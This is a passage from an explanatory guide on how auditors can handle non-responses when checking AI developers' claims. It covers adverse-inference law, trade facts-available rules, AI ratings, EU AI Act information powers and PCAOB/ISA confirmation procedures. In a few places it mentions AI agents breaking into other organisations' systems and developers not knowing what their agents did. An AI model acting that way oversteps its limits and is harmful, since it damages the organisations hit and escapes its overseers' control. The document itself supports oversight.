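Even when all four principles apply, the judge may decline to draw the inference. In *Manzi v King's College Hospital* (2018), the hospital did not call a Dr Hooper as a witness, and the Court of Appeal upheld the trial judge's refusal to hold this against it. Dr Hooper was not central to the claim, and the hospital had a reason for not calling her, which Mondaq's *Drawing an adverse inference from absent witnesses* describes as proportionality.

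The UK Supreme Court has since warned judges against treating Brooke's principles as a checklist. In *Royal Mail Group v Efobi* (2021), quoted in Local Government Lawyer, Lord Leggatt saw a risk of making the question too legal and technical. He preferred that judges use common sense and consider whether the witness was available, what the witness could have told the court, what other evidence there was, and how much the point mattered. An auditor could usefully consider the same things when a cloud provider doesn't answer a request.

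### Why a stranger's silence usually costs nobody

A court draws an adverse inference because it suspects that a party chose to hide something. If the party does not control the missing witness, it may have made no such choice. The other side could often have called the witness too. Mondaq lists this among the Court of Appeal's reasons in *Manzi*.

Penalising a party for an outsider's silence would also give the outsider too much power. For example, a cloud provider in a dispute with a developer over unpaid bills could ruin the developer's defence by ignoring a letter that asks it to confirm the developer's claims.

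Courts can compel a third party to answer. An American litigant can serve a subpoena on a cloud provider that has no part in the case, and an English one can ask the court to order disclosure or summon a witness. A third party that disobeys may be in contempt of court, so it bears the consequence itself. A private auditor has no such power, so a cloud provider's failure to answer an auditor's letter is much weaker evidence than its failure to obey a subpoena.

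The line between party and stranger is not always clear. In *LiButti v. United States* (1997), the US tax authority had seized a racehorse to recover a man's unpaid taxes, and his daughter claimed that the horse was hers. The father was not a party to her lawsuit and refused to testify. A federal appeals court held that his silence could count against her, depending on four things:

- how close the relationship was;
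- how much control she had over him;
- whether they wanted the same outcome;
- what part he had played in the facts of the case.

These factors apply well to AI developers. If Google's cloud division did not answer a question about Google's own training run, the silence would count as Google's own. A provider that owns a stake in a developer shares some of its interests but may not be under its control. A provider whose only tie to the developer is an ordinary customer contract is close to an unrelated third party.

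Missing records need separate treatment. According to *§ 9.07 Adverse Inferences*, a party that destroys records in good faith under a valid retention policy should not face an adverse inference. If a provider routinely deletes its detailed logs after six months and an auditor requests them in month eight, their absence shows only that the request came too late.

### Facts available in trade investigations

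Trade authorities face a harder problem than most courts, because they have to calculate a duty from figures that only the silent firm might have. In an anti-dumping investigation, an authority determines whether a foreign firm sells its goods abroad for less than it charges at home. The authority needs the firm's prices and costs, but it cannot compel a company in another country to provide them.

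Article 6.8 of the World Trade Organization's Anti-Dumping Agreement lets an investigating authority use the *facts available* when a firm refuses access to necessary information, does not provide it within a reasonable period, or significantly impedes the investigation.

When an exporter will not disclose its home price, the authority's choice of substitute can matter more than anything else in the case. Suppose a firm exports steel at $100 a tonne, and its competitors' home prices average $115, with a high of $130. If the authority uses the average, the firm appears to be undercutting its home price by $15 a tonne. If the authority uses the highest price, the difference doubles to $30, and the duty may double too.

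Under American law, the Commerce Department may use substitute information whenever necessary information is missing, whoever is at fault. It may choose a substitute that is unfavourable to the firm only if the firm also failed to cooperate "to the best of its ability". In *Nippon Steel v. United States* (2003), a federal appeals court explained that this means the firm must make its maximum effort but need not be perfect. Commerce does not have to prove that the firm meant to deceive, since carelessness can be enough.

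International rules limit this power. Under Annex II of the Agreement, an authority should tell the firm in detail what information it needs and warn that it may otherwise rely on the facts available. It should not disregard an imperfect answer from a firm that did its best. It should treat figures from a secondary source, such as the petition that started the case, with special care and check them against independent sources where practicable. The WTO's Appellate Body has held that the facts it uses must reasonably replace the missing information, so an authority may not choose a figure simply to punish the firm. Under Annex II, however, a firm that withholds information may still end up worse off than one that cooperates.

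The warning matters because a firm cannot refuse a request it never received. When China imposed duties on American electrical steel, it applied "facts available" to exporters it had not identified. A WTO panel found in 2012 that this broke the rules, because China had not told those exporters what information it required. Similarly, an auditor whose letter went to the wrong mailbox cannot treat the lack of a reply as a refusal.

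A supplier's silence can still hurt a firm that cooperates fully. Mueller, a Mexican exporter of steel pipe, cooperated with Commerce, but one of its suppliers did not provide the cost data Commerce wanted. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that Commerce could consider the need to encourage cooperation when it set Mueller's rate, as long as it gave proper weight to accuracy. The court reasoned partly that Mueller might have been able to pressure the supplier by threatening to take its business elsewhere.

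That reasoning may fit a large AI developer better than the stranger rule does. A cloud provider is legally separate from a developer that is its biggest customer, but it would probably answer if the developer insisted. Before treating the provider as a stranger, an auditor should ask what the developer did to get a reply.

When a figure is missing, an auditor can calculate an upper limit and label it as one. In the model letter's example, the run could not have used more than 3,047,424 accelerator-hours on the cluster in March, even if the provider never replies. The auditor has no legal authority to substitute an unfavourable figure and treat it as the truth.

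### Ratings that count a missing answer

Rating bodies have no power to compel an answer either, but they can publish a low score. Three of them handle missing answers differently.

| Rating | Who answered | What a missing answer does to the score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta did not. | Reviewers rely on public information. Answering the survey also counts in the company's favour as information sharing. |
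| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | Some of the 13 companies prepared their own reports. The researchers searched for public information on the others. | The company gets zero for each of 100 indicators on which it has disclosed too little. |
| CDP environmental scores, 2022 | More than 18,700 companies disclosed. Over 29,500 did not, or gave too little information. | The company gets an F. |

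The Future of Life Institute, whose list of outside testers came up earlier, produces the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades each company's safety practices using public evidence and the survey. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford University researchers, measures only how much companies disclose about their models. CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, collects environmental data at the request of investors and corporate customers.

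A low score may mean either that a company does something badly or that it has not disclosed how it does it. A developer might run excellent internal tests and publish nothing about them. ExxonMobil was among the companies that got an F from CDP in 2022, though it publishes its own climate reports. The F showed that CDP had not received enough information and was not a judgment of the company's emissions.

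CDP replies that an F "does not indicate a failure in environmental stewardship". Anyone who reads the notes will understand this, but most people learned at school that F means failure. The transparency index is easier to defend because it sets out to measure disclosure, so a zero for undisclosed training compute is correct however much compute the company used. Under some indicators, a company can earn the point by stating clearly that it does not do something.

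The objection is strongest against the AI Safety Index, since its grades are supposed to reflect safety and not just openness. The Institute's survey partly addresses this by letting companies describe practices they have not published. A company that ignores the survey has missed an easy chance to correct the record, but it may have done so because its lawyers are cautious or because it dislikes the Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation.

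An index that leaves out silent companies will make an industry look more open than it is, and a secretive company could protect its reputation by not replying. The average score on the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. In 2024 the researchers asked 19 companies to submit reports and scored only the 14 that agreed. In 2025 they also scored companies that had not taken part, and they changed many of the indicators. Some of the fall therefore probably reflects the new method, although the researchers also think openness has declined.

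A rating body can avoid most of this confusion by publishing two marks, one for how much a company disclosed and one for the quality of what it disclosed. A silent company would get a low mark for disclosure and no mark for quality.

### Duties that now bind AI developers

Companies may ignore a rating survey, but the European Union's AI Act obliges them to answer some questions. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for any information necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, and the provider must supply it. A provider is the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, so the duty covers developers such as OpenAI but not the cloud companies that rent them chips.

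Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that is probably a mistake, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

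In its formal requests, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, monitoring and the access they give to outside evaluators. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the copyright requests went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. For some companies, then, not answering informal questions led to a formal request. The Commission left some developers out of the safety requests because it was already in close contact with them, so a developer's absence from the list was not a bad sign.

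These first requests were less clearly binding than most coverage suggests. Mondaq calls them legally binding, and under Article 91 the provider "shall supply" the information. But Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Elsewhere in the Act, under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, which covers certain AI systems and not the models themselves, nobody has to answer a simple request, though anyone who does must not mislead.

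Article 91 makes no such distinction, so developers probably had a duty to reply. In practice, ignoring a first request might have had few consequences. According to Euractiv, an unanswered request leads to a second one, after which the company risks a fine. The Commission must also let the company respond before imposing a fine, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the company at least 21 days to comment on the preliminary findings.

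Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had answered the first safety requests. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission sent both companies further questions in early November, asking how many incidents they had had and which took place in Europe. Both had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. Virkkunen said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

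A duty to answer does not help much with that last difficulty, since a developer can report only the incidents it has found. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several European organisations and researchers, including Stuart Russell, make the related argument that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results.

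The European Commission can already evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It may demand access to the infrastructure that hosts the model and the same levels of access to the model that the developer's own employees have. On paper, that is more than the assessors inside OpenAI received in November. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contract they have had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months, which could be a problem for many of the evaluators who know these models best.

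Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo audits from 2028. This entitles the auditor to the developer's cooperation, but does not by itself oblige anyone else to answer the auditor's letters.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Does it reach cloud providers or testing partners? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | The company that provides the model | Article 91 does not name them. A cloud company that also provides models must answer about its own compliance. |
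| AI Act, Article 92 | The company that provides the model | Only indirectly. The developer may have to arrange access to machines it rents. |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | The developer | An audit duty on the developer does not in itself bind them. |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nobody, in law | No. The signatories made voluntary promises about their own conduct. |

The EU could have written Article 91 more broadly. Under Article 67 of its Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, the Commission can question any business that may reasonably know about a suspected infringement, including the platform's auditors. A similar rule for AI would let the Commission ask a cloud provider for a customer's accelerator-hours without going through the customer.

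The White House accord is weaker than any of these laws. A signatory that never hired an external auditor would publicly break its promise but face no fine under the accord. Its silence could still damage its reputation, especially if the other five companies kept their promises. Existing laws still apply to the signatories, and California has since sued one of them, OpenAI.

### Consent given in advance

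Since no law obliges a cloud provider or an evaluator to answer an auditor, the most practical substitute is a clause in its contract with the developer. The developer agrees, before there is any particular claim to check, that the other party may answer certain questions. An invented clause for a cloud contract might read:

> Developer X authorises Provider A to tell Developer X's appointed auditor how many accelerator-hours Provider A allocated to Developer X, with dates and chip types. Provider A will reply within 15 working days, or state in writing which question it cannot answer and why. Developer X may not withdraw this authority for a period that has already begun. Provider A will tell the auditor if Developer X asks it not to reply.

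The third sentence prevents the developer from withdrawing consent after something has gone wrong. The last one means the auditor will hear about it if the developer asks the provider to stay silent.

A developer's contract with an evaluator should include the wider consent that the auditor would otherwise have to seek after the tests. It should also bar the developer from ending the contract because the evaluator answered truthfully, although no clause can make the developer hire that evaluator again.

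Cloud companies already accept more intrusive terms from banks. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms' contracts for critical computing services to give rights of access, inspection and audit to the firm, any third party it appoints and its regulator. British banks often answer auditors under a standing authority that the customer signed once. Neither arrangement was designed for AI developers, but they suggest that a clause about accelerator-hours would be feasible.

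Advance consent gets much of its value from being given before the developer knows whether it will have to defend a claim. If a developer refuses the consent clause when it signs the contract in January, its lawyers might only be cautious. If it makes a claim about a June training run and then refuses in July to let the provider answer, the refusal is much more suspicious. With the clause in force, the developer can no longer refuse in July.

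Advance consent and a legal duty can both make later silence more informative, because they remove many of the innocent reasons for it. The next table uses invented rates to show what could happen to 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false.

| Situation | Silent if false | Silent if true | Silences about false and true claims | Chance that the claim is false after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty and no consent | 60% | 40% | 60 and 360 | 14% |
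| A duty or advance consent | 30% | 5% | 30 and 45 | 40% |
| A provider that answers nearly everyone | 2% | 2% | 2 and 18 | 10% |

In the second row, the duty leads some parties with bad news to answer, but it has a much larger effect on those with good news. Few honest parties stay silent, so a missing reply becomes worth investigating. The auditor also gets 925 replies instead of 580, which may be the greater benefit if the replies are honest.

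The third row shows that not every duty makes silence suspicious. A provider that doesn't care whether its customer told the truth will answer almost every letter once it has permission. When it doesn't, the most likely explanation is still a lost message or an employee on holiday, so the auditor should send the letter again before concluding anything about the developer.

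## What the auditor does next and how to record a non-response

The PCAOB's procedure also starts with sending the letter again. An auditor who gets no reply to a positive request has to follow up with the confirming party. The Board first proposed requiring a second request unless the auditor knew that the party was unlikely to answer. Several audit firms found this too prescriptive, so the final standard leaves the form of the follow-up open, and the PCAOB accepts even an automated reminder. An auditor who has sent only a few letters should do more, such as checking the address again and telephoning, because if the first e-mail went to a dead mailbox, the reminder will go there too.

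If the follow-up fails, AS 2310 requires the auditor to perform alternative procedures on the same item. For a customer's unpaid bill, the auditor could check whether the customer later paid it, or look at the shipping papers. The auditor must also consider what the failure means for the risk that the claim is wrong, whether by mistake or through fraud.

The auditor may skip alternative procedures that could not change the result. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor sends confirmation requests for 50 invoices and gets 45 satisfactory replies. Alternative procedures clear two of the other five. The auditor can leave the last three unchecked if assuming that all three are completely wrong, and scaling that error up to the invoices outside the sample, would not change the overall conclusion. This will seldom be possible in AI audits, because a single unanswered request may concern the whole claim.

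Auditors of AI developers should send the letter even when a reply seems unlikely, because they have hardly any past requests to judge by. For customers' debts, the PCAOB lets an auditor go straight to indirect evidence if past requests went unanswered and the auditor expects the same again, but the auditor must document the decision. According to ICAEW's *Updating and enhancing external audit confirmations*, enforcement cases in Britain indicate that some firms had given up on confirmation without trying.

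### Eight ways to end up without an answer

All the outcomes that the PCAOB counts as non-responses lead to alternative procedures, but the auditor learns different things from them. The finer division in the table is a suggestion for AI audits and does not come from a standard.

| What happened | What to do first | What the auditor may infer |
|---|---|---|
| The request came back undelivered. | Find an address without the developer's help and resend. | Nothing about the claim. If the developer supplied the address, its contact list needs checking. |
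| No reply came. | Send a reminder and telephone. | Very little until the auditor knows that someone received the request. |
| The party acknowledged the request but didn't answer it. | Ask who has it and what is causing the delay. | The address works. The answer may be slow to prepare, or awkward. |
| The party refused, citing confidentiality. | Ask for the clause or policy, and get the developer's consent. | The party believes it may not answer. This says nothing about the claim if the rule is older than the claim and covers every customer. |
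| The party refused without giving a reason. | Ask for one, and ask the developer whether it objected. | The party chose not to answer. This deserves more attention if it usually answers such letters. |
| The party answered only orally. | Ask for the same answer in writing. | What the speaker said, as a lead for other tests. |
| The party answered some of the questions. | Ask about the rest. | The answers count as replies. The gap may mark the limit of the party's records or of its permission. |
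| The developer blocked the request. | Ask the developer for its reasons and test them. | Nothing about what the party would have said, but possibly something about the developer. |

The PCAOB has a separate category for a partial answer, "incomplete response", while ISA 505 counts a failure to "fully respond" as a non-response. Either way, the auditor keeps the answers that arrived and finds other evidence for the missing ones. If a cloud provider reports the hours on one cluster but skips the question about its other chips, the auditor should record a reply for the cluster and a non-response for the other chips.

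An oral answer can still be useful. A commenter told the PCAOB that a video recording of a call should be no less reliable than a written reply. The Board kept its rule that only written replies count, but it allows the auditor to consider the recording when deciding how much alternative work to do. If an account manager says by phone that a cluster was idle "until about the 20th", the auditor has a good reason to check the bill for 20 March.

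The category may change over several weeks, as when a party ignores two messages, acknowledges the third and then refuses. The auditor should record each stage with its date. Otherwise a later reader might think the party refused at once or never replied.

### Suspicion without confirmation

An auditor may never treat a missing reply to a positive request as agreement, but must consider whether it points to fraud. These rules can look contradictory, because if a missing reply proves nothing, it is hard to see why it should cause concern.

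The auditor must decide whether to accept a claim and how hard to investigate it. Accepting it requires supporting evidence, and an unanswered letter provides none, however innocent the reason for the silence. The auditor can use any hint, even a weak one, to decide how hard to investigate. In the earlier invented example, silence raised the chance that a claim was false from 10% to 25%, which is a reason to do more work. The file should therefore record the claim as unconfirmed and the risk as higher, but should not describe the claim as disproved.

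The auditor can raise the assessed risk only for a reason that fits the case. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 505* (2018), an Irish edition of ISA 505, gives the example of a response rate lower than the auditor expected. It also mentions a higher rate, which is easier to overlook. If an auditor writes to the owners of 20 obscure websites and all 20 answer within a day in similar words, somebody may have given the auditor 20 addresses they control and written the replies themselves.

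### When the developer forbids the request

A developer can block a confirmation by forbidding the auditor to write to the outside party or by quietly asking that party not to answer. In the second case the auditor may see only that no reply came, and so has good reason to ask both sides whether they have discussed the letter.

Taxmann's *Audit procedures for external confirmations*, a commentary on India's version of ISA 505, distinguishes a company's refusal to allow a request from a non-response, because the auditor must first test the company's reason for refusing.

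A developer may object that a letter to a company its AI agents broke into would upset settlement talks. The auditor can ask to see the correspondence about the talks and offer to send a narrower question that the developer's lawyers have read. If there are no talks, or the developer rejects every wording and every date before publication, the objection starts to look like an excuse.

Under ISA 505 the auditor also performs alternative procedures. If these fail, or if the refusal is unreasonable, the auditor must tell those charged with governance, usually the board or its audit committee, and consider what this means for the audit opinion. An unreasonable refusal may also be a warning sign of fraud, which the auditor evaluates under ISA 240. A revised ISA 240 applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2025).

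AS 2310 does not address such refusals because the PCAOB considered its other standards sufficient. Under those standards, the auditor must tell the audit committee about unreasonable restrictions, and must bear in mind that people can conceal fraud by withholding evidence. An auditor of an AI developer should agree at the start which board members will hear about a blocked request. If the only contact is the executive who made the claim, that executive could decide whether anyone else learns of the refusal.

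### Other evidence for the same claim

The PCAOB also prefers outside sources when auditors perform alternative procedures. It gives no examples for AI, so the table applies its approach by analogy.

| Claim | Alternative procedure | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| "We used no chips on this cluster in March." | View the provider's billing console directly. | Use through an account that the console doesn't show, and use at other providers |
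| "We paid for 4.9 million accelerator-hours." | Compare invoices with bank payments, and both with power records. | What the chips computed, and whether every paid hour was a working hour |
| "The intrusion reached 15 machines." | Examine the affected organisation's logs. | Activity the logs missed or no longer hold, and other victims |
| "An outside laboratory found no serious problem." | Obtain the laboratory's original report. | Later changes to the model, and results that the laboratory left out |
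| "The laboratory was free to publish." | Read the signed contract and its amendments. | Informal pressure and unwritten promises |

**The billing console.** The PCAOB's example of an alternative procedure for cash is to view the balance on the bank's secure website. The auditor has to establish that the website is genuine, and may then log in with details from the company or watch an employee log in. For a cloud console, the auditor should type the provider's address instead of following the developer's link, and should choose the dates and filters. A large customer often pays for many accounts through one master account, so the auditor should ask to see that account and the list of accounts under it. A screenshot is much weaker evidence, because the developer decides what it shows and can edit it.

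An invoice from the developer may be false, but a matching payment on a statement obtained from the bank is hard to explain unless someone bought something. At an invented price of $2 per accelerator-hour, the 4,915,200 hours in the model letter would cost $9,830,400. A payment of that size before 1 March would fit the claim, but it would not prove that the run used the hours. A payment in March would not help at all if the developer kept paying for reserved chips that sat idle.

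Power records could distinguish idle chips from working ones. The 4,096 H100s alone draw at most about 2.9 megawatts, or some 2,130 megawatt-hours over March. A meter covering only their room should show the difference clearly, but on a site that draws 100 megawatts, a fall of less than 3% could be hard to distinguish from changes in other customers' loads. The provider that has just refused to answer may also hold the room's meter readings.

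**The affected organisation's logs.** Lawyers may stop an organisation from signing a statement about a break-in but still let the auditor read the relevant log entries. The auditor can check network addresses and times against the developer's account, and can count the machines involved without relying on anyone's summary. This requires the organisation's cooperation, so it is more likely to work if the organisation has replied but refused to draw conclusions than if it has never replied. If it never replies, the best evidence may be a software host's records or the developer's dated notice to the organisation, which would show what the developer told it but not how far the intruder got.

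**The evaluator's report.** If the laboratory is not allowed to send its report, the developer can supply a copy, but the auditor must check that the copy is complete. One way is to compute the file's hash, or digital fingerprint, and ask the laboratory whether it matches the final version's. The laboratory could answer without disclosing any of the report. A match would show that the developer had not altered the file, but the auditor would still need to ask whether there were other reports.

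The FRC's 2023 draft of the British standard suggests further steps when a bank does not reply, such as visiting it with management to get confirmation in person, or searching minutes for unexpected balances. An auditor could similarly visit a data centre, though finding the machines idle in November would reveal little about their use in March. Board minutes may be more useful, because directors often have to approve large contracts. If the minutes record the approval of a contract with a provider missing from the developer's list, the auditor could write to that provider next.

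### Claims that only a reply can support

Sometimes no alternative will do. ISA 505 gives two examples:

- The evidence exists only outside the company. The number of customer records an intruder deleted may be such a fact, if the developer's transcripts do not cover the deletion and only the victim has a backup.
- The auditor cannot rely on the company's evidence because of a risk of fraud, for instance because managers may have overridden controls or colluded with staff. Invoices and job logs from the developer are then of little use, however well they agree with each other.

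If the auditor has decided that a reply is necessary and none arrives, ISA 505 allows no substitute, and the auditor has to consider the effect on the opinion. The PCAOB's position is similar but looser. It accepts that an auditor may find the other evidence insufficient, for example after noticing signs of fraud during the confirmation process. An auditor should mark which requests need a reply before sending them, because after a refusal, with a deadline close, auditors can easily persuade themselves that the invoices were good enough. ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit* warns that others may challenge an auditor who relied on weaker evidence for something that direct confirmation could have tested.

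### From missing evidence to a qualified conclusion

PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017) lets the auditor report a scope limitation through either the disclaimer of opinion described earlier or a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts "except for" the possible effects of the missing evidence. The auditor chooses according to how important the missing work was, how large the possible error is and how many items it could affect.

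| Invented case | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| A provider doesn't answer, but the auditor views its billing records directly and finds them sufficient. | Unqualified |
| One of 12 safety claims depends on a laboratory that doesn't answer, and the other evidence for that claim is thin. | Qualified for that claim |
| Nine of the 12 claims depend on job logs that nobody can produce. | None |
| The developer forbids all letters to cloud providers, and compute is central to the audit. | None |
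| A provider's reply shows heavy use of the cluster during the supposed pause, and further checks bear this out. | The claim is wrong |

A restriction imposed by the company gets stricter treatment. If it significantly limits the audit, the PCAOB says the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. Two developers with the same unconfirmed figure could therefore receive different conclusions if one's provider refused to confirm it and the other developer forbade the auditor to send its provider a letter. This seems fair, because a developer that could turn a likely adverse finding into a mild exception by blocking one letter would have a strong incentive to do so.

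Only the last case in the table justifies calling the claim wrong. The auditor needs positive evidence of an error to do that, and unanswered letters don't provide it, however many there are.

AS 3105 also distinguishes missing evidence from uncertainty about the future. If a developer says it will keep a run paused until it has better safeguards, the auditor cannot test that promise, but this is not a scope limitation because the evidence does not exist yet. If the provider deleted its March logs in September, the evidence did exist, so the auditor may have to qualify the conclusion even if the deletion was routine.

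Under the PCAOB's rules, the exception in a qualified opinion must concern what may be wrong in the accounts, not the auditor's difficulty in checking them. The PCAOB therefore rejects the wording "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit". It also rejects "subject to" as too weak. For an AI developer, the auditor should write "except for any further use of the cluster that we might have found", then explain what was missing and why.

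### A record for a provider that cites confidentiality

Suppose the auditor sent the model letter on 12 October 2026 and Provider A refused to answer it. The record below is invented, and an auditor could adapt it for other refusals. It should let a colleague who knows nothing about the case see what happened and reach an independent view.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Claim | Developer X says that it paused its training run on cluster TC-7 at 00:00 UTC on 1 March 2026, after using 4,915,200 accelerator-hours. |
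| Exact question | Question 2 of the letter: "How many did you allocate to it on TC-7 from 00:00 UTC on 1 March 2026 to 00:00 UTC on 1 April 2026?" "It" is Developer X and the unit is H100 accelerator-hours. Questions 1 and 3 are in the attached copy. |
| Recipient | Head of Metering and Billing Records, Provider A. We checked the name and address through Provider A's public switchboard on 9 October. |
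| Sent and due | Sent on 12 October, with a reply due by 2 November. |
| Reminders | E-mail on 3 November. Telephone call on 10 November, when an assistant said that the legal department had the letter. |
| Consent | We enclosed Developer X's signed consent with the letter. On 12 November Developer X also signed Provider A's own release form, and we sent it the next day. |
| Reply | Letter of 20 November from Provider A's legal department, declining to answer any of the questions. |
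| Reason given | Provider A does not give usage data to customers' auditors, even with consent. It sent us the policy, which dates from 2024 and covers all customers. |
| Influence by the developer | Developer X and Provider A each state in writing that Developer X did not ask Provider A to refuse. |
| Category | Refused for confidentiality. |
| Alternative work | On 25 November we viewed Developer X's master account on Provider A's website. For TC-7 it showed 4,915,200 hours before 1 March and none in March. Elsewhere at Provider A it showed 212,040 hours in March. The invoices agreed with payments on statements that we obtained from Developer X's bank. |
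| Work we could not do | Provider A holds the power readings for TC-7, and its refusal covers them. |
| Remaining doubt | A subsidiary could have used TC-7 through an account outside the master account. We have only Developer X's job logs for the purpose of the 212,040 hours. We did not test for use at other providers. |
| Risk of error or fraud | No change because of the refusal, since the policy is older than the claim and Developer X gave its consent promptly. |
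| Effect on the conclusion | Qualified for possible use of TC-7 through other accounts. |

Most of the entries are routine, but the one on consent could change the interpretation. If Developer X had taken five weeks to sign the release form, or had crossed out March, the auditor would have to reconsider the risk of fraud, even if Provider A's letter had been the same.

The entry on remaining doubt should contain figures where possible, because they are more useful to a reader than a general remark that some uncertainty remains. The 212,040 hours are equivalent to 285 chips running throughout March, or about 7% of the 4,096 chips in the original run. With that many chips, Developer X could not have continued the run at anything like its earlier speed.

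Some auditors might give an unqualified conclusion here, because AS 2310 treats direct access to an outside party's records as a substitute for confirming cash. The case for the exception is that a bank account is a single item, while a company can have cloud accounts that its master account doesn't list. The exception might be unnecessary if the auditor also obtained a list of Developer X's subsidiaries and Provider A's invoices to each of them.

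### What to say in public

Readers will see a sentence or two about the refusal, not the whole file. A fair version for this case would be:

> We asked Provider A how much Developer X used the TC-7 cluster before and after 1 March 2026. Developer X had consented, but Provider A declined because it does not give customers' usage data to auditors. We viewed Developer X's main account on Provider A's billing system, and it showed no use of TC-7 in March. In our opinion, Developer X's statement that it paused the run on TC-7 is accurate, except for any use through other accounts, which Provider A's answer might have revealed. We did not check whether Developer X used chips at other providers.

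It is just as easy to be unfair in the developer's favour as against it.

| Unfair wording | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Provider A refused to back up Developer X's claim." | It suggests that Provider A doubted the claim, and omits the general policy. |
| "Provider A did not dispute the pause." | It turns a refusal into agreement. |
| "Independent checks verified that Developer X paused its training." | It hides the refusal and widens a claim about one cluster to all training. |
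| "We were unable to confirm the pause." | It is true, but readers can't tell whether the auditor met a policy, a lost letter or a hostile developer. |
| "Developer X cooperated fully, but questions remain." | It hints at a problem without naming the question that remains. |

If the developer blocked the request, the auditor should say so plainly: "Developer X did not allow us to write to Provider A." This statement may damage the developer's reputation, but it describes what the developer did. The auditor can also give the developer's reason and say whether the evidence supported it.

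The PCAOB does not let a company explain the limits of its audit in a note to its accounts, because describing the audit's scope is the auditor's job. For the same reason, a paragraph in the developer's announcement cannot replace the auditor's own statement. The auditor should get the right to publish refusals before starting work, much as Apollo did for attestations that OpenAI declines to give.

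### Counting the missing replies

An auditor who sends many letters also has to decide how to treat the unanswered ones when calculating a rate. Suppose a developer says it correctly told 20 organisations what its agents had done to their systems, and the auditor writes to all 20. Fourteen confirm the developer's account, one disputes it, and five do not answer.

| How the auditor treats the five missing replies | Exceptions | Exception rate |
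|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 1 of 15 | 6.7% |
| Assumes that all five would have agreed | 1 of 20 | 5% |
| Assumes that all five would have disagreed | 6 of 20 | 30% |

The rate is 6.7% among the organisations that replied, but it could be anywhere from 5% to 30% among all 20. The 30% is the highest rate consistent with the replies, not necessarily a likely one, and the auditor can calculate it without knowing why five organisations stayed silent. The PCAOB uses the same worst case, requiring an auditor who wants to skip alternative procedures to count each untested item as entirely wrong.

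Alternative procedures narrow the range, so they are a much better use of the auditor's time than arguing about what the five non-responses meant. If the auditor examines the logs of three of the five silent organisations and finds that they match the developer's account, only two replies are still in doubt, and the rate must lie between 1 in 20 (5%) and 3 in 20 (15%).

A developer might prefer to announce that "93% of respondents confirmed our account". That figure is correct (14 of 15), but readers can't tell from it that a quarter of the organisations didn't respond. A fair statement is only slightly longer: "Of 20 organisations, 14 agreed, one disagreed and five did not answer."

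The range covers only the organisations the auditor wrote to. If the 20 were a random sample from 200, scaling up would give between 10 and 60 exceptions, and sampling error would widen that range at both ends. The range also assumes the 14 agreements are correct, although some people agree without checking.

Counting only unanswered requests can also understate how much computing is unconfirmed. If the auditor asks 20 cloud providers to confirm a total of 100 million accelerator-hours, and the five that don't reply account for 40 million, then 25% of the requests are unanswered but 40% of the computing is unconfirmed. The auditor should report both percentages.

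A declared compute figure may be wrong by more than an accountant would expect. Companies that cheat on their accounts often claim money they don't have, and that error can't exceed the amount claimed. A developer that wants to look cautious would understate its compute, and the true figure could be many times what it declared. Suppose it declares 2 million accelerator-hours for March at a provider that hasn't replied, and the signed contract limits it to 8,192 chips. March has 744 hours, so those chips could supply at most 8,192 × 744 = 6,094,848 accelerator-hours, and the developer may have left out up to about 4.1 million. Without a contract or another record that sets such a limit, the auditor should report the maximum understatement as unknown.
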